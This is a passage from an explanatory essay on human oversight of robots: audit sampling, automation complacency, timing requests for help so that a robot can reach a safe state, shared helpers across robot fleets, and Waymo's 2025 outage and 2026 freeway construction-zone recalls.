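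When developers retrain the rule, they should give each audited run a weight of 20 and leave the unwatched runs unlabeled instead of marking them "fine". Gao and colleagues make the same correction for actions that people rarely chose. The weighting also multiplies mistakes, so that one nervous takeover counts as 20. Somebody should therefore review the recording of each takeover before it goes into the training data. Operators who step in early will also inflate the count, because the arm may have been about to ask for help.

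The sampling rate can differ between groups of runs. The factory could watch 20% of the runs with a new supplier's housings and 2% of the rest, weighting each watched run by 5 or 50 respectively. No group should have a rate of zero, or its misses will go undetected.

Audits are slow to find rare hazards. If a hazard turns up in ten runs that nobody would otherwise watch, a 5% audit has a 60% chance of missing all ten. Operators also won't take over in response to a crack they can't see, so the factory needs to inspect a random sample of finished parts as well.

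Audits depend on the auditor's attention, and people who rely on an automatic monitor tend to watch less closely. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers work on several flight-simulation tasks while an automatic system looked after the engine gauges. Volunteers whose system had constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures than those whose system varied in reliability. When monitoring was their only task, volunteers detected failures efficiently in both cases. An operator who audits the arm between other jobs is also monitoring alongside other tasks, so audits should be a separate job. Staging an occasional fault, such as placing a rubber hand in the fixture, would show whether the auditor is paying attention.

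### What the robot should do while it waits

If the robot needs a person to prevent the harm, its request has to come early enough that

$$t_{\text{harm}} > t_{\text{response}} + t_{\text{correction}}$$

where *t*<sub>harm</sub> is the time from the request until the harm happens, *t*<sub>response</sub> is the time until the person acts, and *t*<sub>correction</sub> is the time the correction takes. Suppose the operator needs 8 seconds to put down other work, look at the camera view and take control, and 2 seconds to back the connector off. The arm would have to ask 10 seconds before a pin snaps. An insertion takes only 12 seconds, so there would rarely be any sign of trouble that early.

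The arm needs far less warning if it can reach a safe state on its own. If it can stop pushing within 0.2 seconds, a request 0.3 seconds before the pin snaps is early enough, because the arm can hold still until the operator arrives. A slow response from the operator then wastes production time but doesn't break anything. Designers should therefore first choose a safe state for each stage of the task, then set the threshold so that the arm asks for help while it can still reach it.

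Holding still isn't always safe. An arm that has trapped a colleague's hand against the fixture needs to release the pressure, while one carrying a heavy part must not open its gripper. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that autonomous vehicles generally stop and ask for remote assistance when they are unsure what to do. That works on a quiet street, but at 29 metres per second (about 65 mph), a car covers 290 metres in the 10 seconds a remote helper might take to respond, and it needs 140 metres to stop even with moderately firm braking at 3 m/s². If the car first notices a closed lane 100 metres ahead, help would come too late, and braking at that rate would not stop the car in time. It would have needed to slow down earlier, when it was only unsure.

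Designers should plan for slow responses rather than average ones. If half of all responses take under 8 seconds but one in 20 takes more than 30, a robot that can wait safely for only 10 seconds will regularly run out of time. The robot also needs a plan for when nobody answers, and it should not carry on with the risky action after a time limit.

Response time affects the training labels too. An operator called away from other work needs 8 seconds, or 80 frames, to respond. Extending the label window from ten frames to 80 would mostly add noise, so it would usually be better to keep the short window and rely on the arm to stop itself.

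### When many robots meet the same hazard

People who plan staffing tend to assume that robots will need help at different times. With 20 arms that each make one request an hour, and a minute to answer each request, one operator is busy for a third of the time. If a new hazard makes every arm ask for help after each five minutes of work, the operator can still answer only 60 requests an hour, so each arm gets an answer once every 20 minutes. It spends 5 of those minutes working, 1 with the operator and 14 waiting.

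Twenty requests in five minutes, when one or two would be normal, almost certainly have a common cause. A supervisor who finds it can pause the line or give one answer for all the arms. A hazard that doesn't trigger requests is much worse, because arms running the same rule will all miss it. If 30% of the housings in a batch split, 20 arms making 300 insertions an hour each would ruin 1,800 housings an hour.

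*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is a family of methods for sharing a few helpers among many robots. At each step, the computer gives every robot a priority and assigns the available helpers to the highest-priority robots. The version the researchers proposed bases priority on whether the robot has broken a constraint and needs a manual reset, how uncertain its policy is, and how likely it is to fail. In simulations with 100 robots, its return on human effort was up to 8.8 times that of the comparison methods.

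Ranking works best when some robots need help more urgently than others. If one hazard stops every robot in the same way, their priorities will be about equal, and ranking them can't make up for a shortage of helpers. A robot that scores as safe on all three signals will stay at the bottom of the list, even if its situation is dangerous.

The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 caused a surge of this kind. Waymo designed its cars to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops. They crossed more than 7,000 of these lights on the Saturday of the outage, but sometimes asked for confirmation first. Waymo had set up these checks early in its deployment and found that they worked in smaller outages. "Fleet response" agents answer the cars' questions, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

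As the outage went on, Waymo paused its service, told cars to pull over and park, and sent them back to depots in waves. Parking is a reasonable safe state for one car, but it gets harder when many cars need to park at once. A post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society describes robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, and notes that clearing such a jam may mean moving particular cars first. That is difficult if helpers deal with each car separately. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also took down cellular networks. A car that loses its connection can't get an answer, however many helpers are free.

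Koopman thought the cars' software had not failed and called the outage an "operational management failure". Waymo's main technical remedy was to give the cars information about regional outages so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. This should prevent another surge of requests like this one. It does less for a surge with a different cause, such as an earthquake, although Waymo also promised to improve its emergency procedures. Waymo's account doesn't give the number of requests or the length of the delays.

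### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

On freeways, cars drove into places they should have avoided. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, Waymo described six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

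Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software and began to resume freeway service on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that closed-lane incidents then recurred, with eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. The department cited repeated entries into zones where people were working, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*. Waymo said that no collisions or injuries had resulted and that it was still working on a remedy (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026).

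Little is public about the role of remote help in these events. In the July filing, Waymo mentions operational changes to "enable more Remote Assistance capability" after a car enters a freeway construction zone. It doesn't say whether any car asked for help before driving in, or whether a helper could have responded in time. A car that fails to recognise a construction zone has no obvious reason to ask about it, so some cars plausibly didn't ask for help when they needed it, but this is an inference.

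The two events show that a fleet can get into trouble by making more requests than its available helpers can handle, or by entering a danger that people would have wanted it to avoid. Neither event shows whether Waymo learned its asking rule from past interventions, wrote it by hand or combined the two.

### Choosing an update

When an audit finds misses, lowering the threshold is the quickest response. It works if the arm's score was already rising before the takeover. Suppose the threshold is 0.25 and the highest scores before the three audit takeovers were 0.23, 0.21 and 0.04. A threshold of 0.20 would catch the first two, provided the scores rose early enough. A threshold low enough to catch the third would make the arm ask almost all the time. Before changing the threshold, the factory can use the audited runs without a takeover to estimate how many extra false alarms to expect.

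Raising the threshold again is justified only if audits show that misses have fallen as well as requests, because the robot also makes fewer requests when the rule misses more cases where it needs help.

Retraining makes sense for the miss at 0.04 if the sensor readings were unusual but the rule did not use them. One example is too few to learn from, so the factory would have to stage more. If the readings were normal, as with a cracked housing, the arm needs another sensor or an inspection instead. Developers should also retrain or at least recalibrate the rule whenever the robot policy changes.

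Each retraining should include the fully watched runs from before deployment, except those that no longer match the policy or the task. Some audited runs should stay out of training to serve as a test. The new rule can first run silently beside the old one while developers compare the two on runs that a person watched. Audits still need to continue after the release. Claims Journal reports that US regulators are examining a Waymo update meant to stop its cars from passing stopped school buses, because most of the violations happened after the company said the fix was in place.

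Returning to full monitoring of all 9,800 runs would take about 31 hours a week more than the audit, but it might save more time than that. If a quarter of the 57 unwatched moments each ruined a housing, at 200 minutes of lost production apiece, the factory lost about 48 hours, and constant watching would have been worthwhile. But given the uncertainty in the audit, the loss could be anywhere from 8 to 143 hours. A second week of audits would be a sensible next step if only housings are at stake.

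If a hazard could injure someone, the factory should act after a single miss. For example, if an auditor sees the arm start to push with a colleague's hand in the fixture, the factory should stop the arm, or have someone watch every run if that person can reliably intervene in time. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo has done something similar on freeways, stopping driverless rides but continuing to test with trained specialists behind the wheel. A new supplier, tool or policy is also a good reason to watch every run for a while, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

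The factory needs to decide in advance when full monitoring can end. The rule of three gives a target for the number of watched runs without a missed request. For a failure as serious as a trapped hand, no practical number of runs would be enough, so the arm would also need a guard or a sensor that stops it without waiting for anyone to answer.
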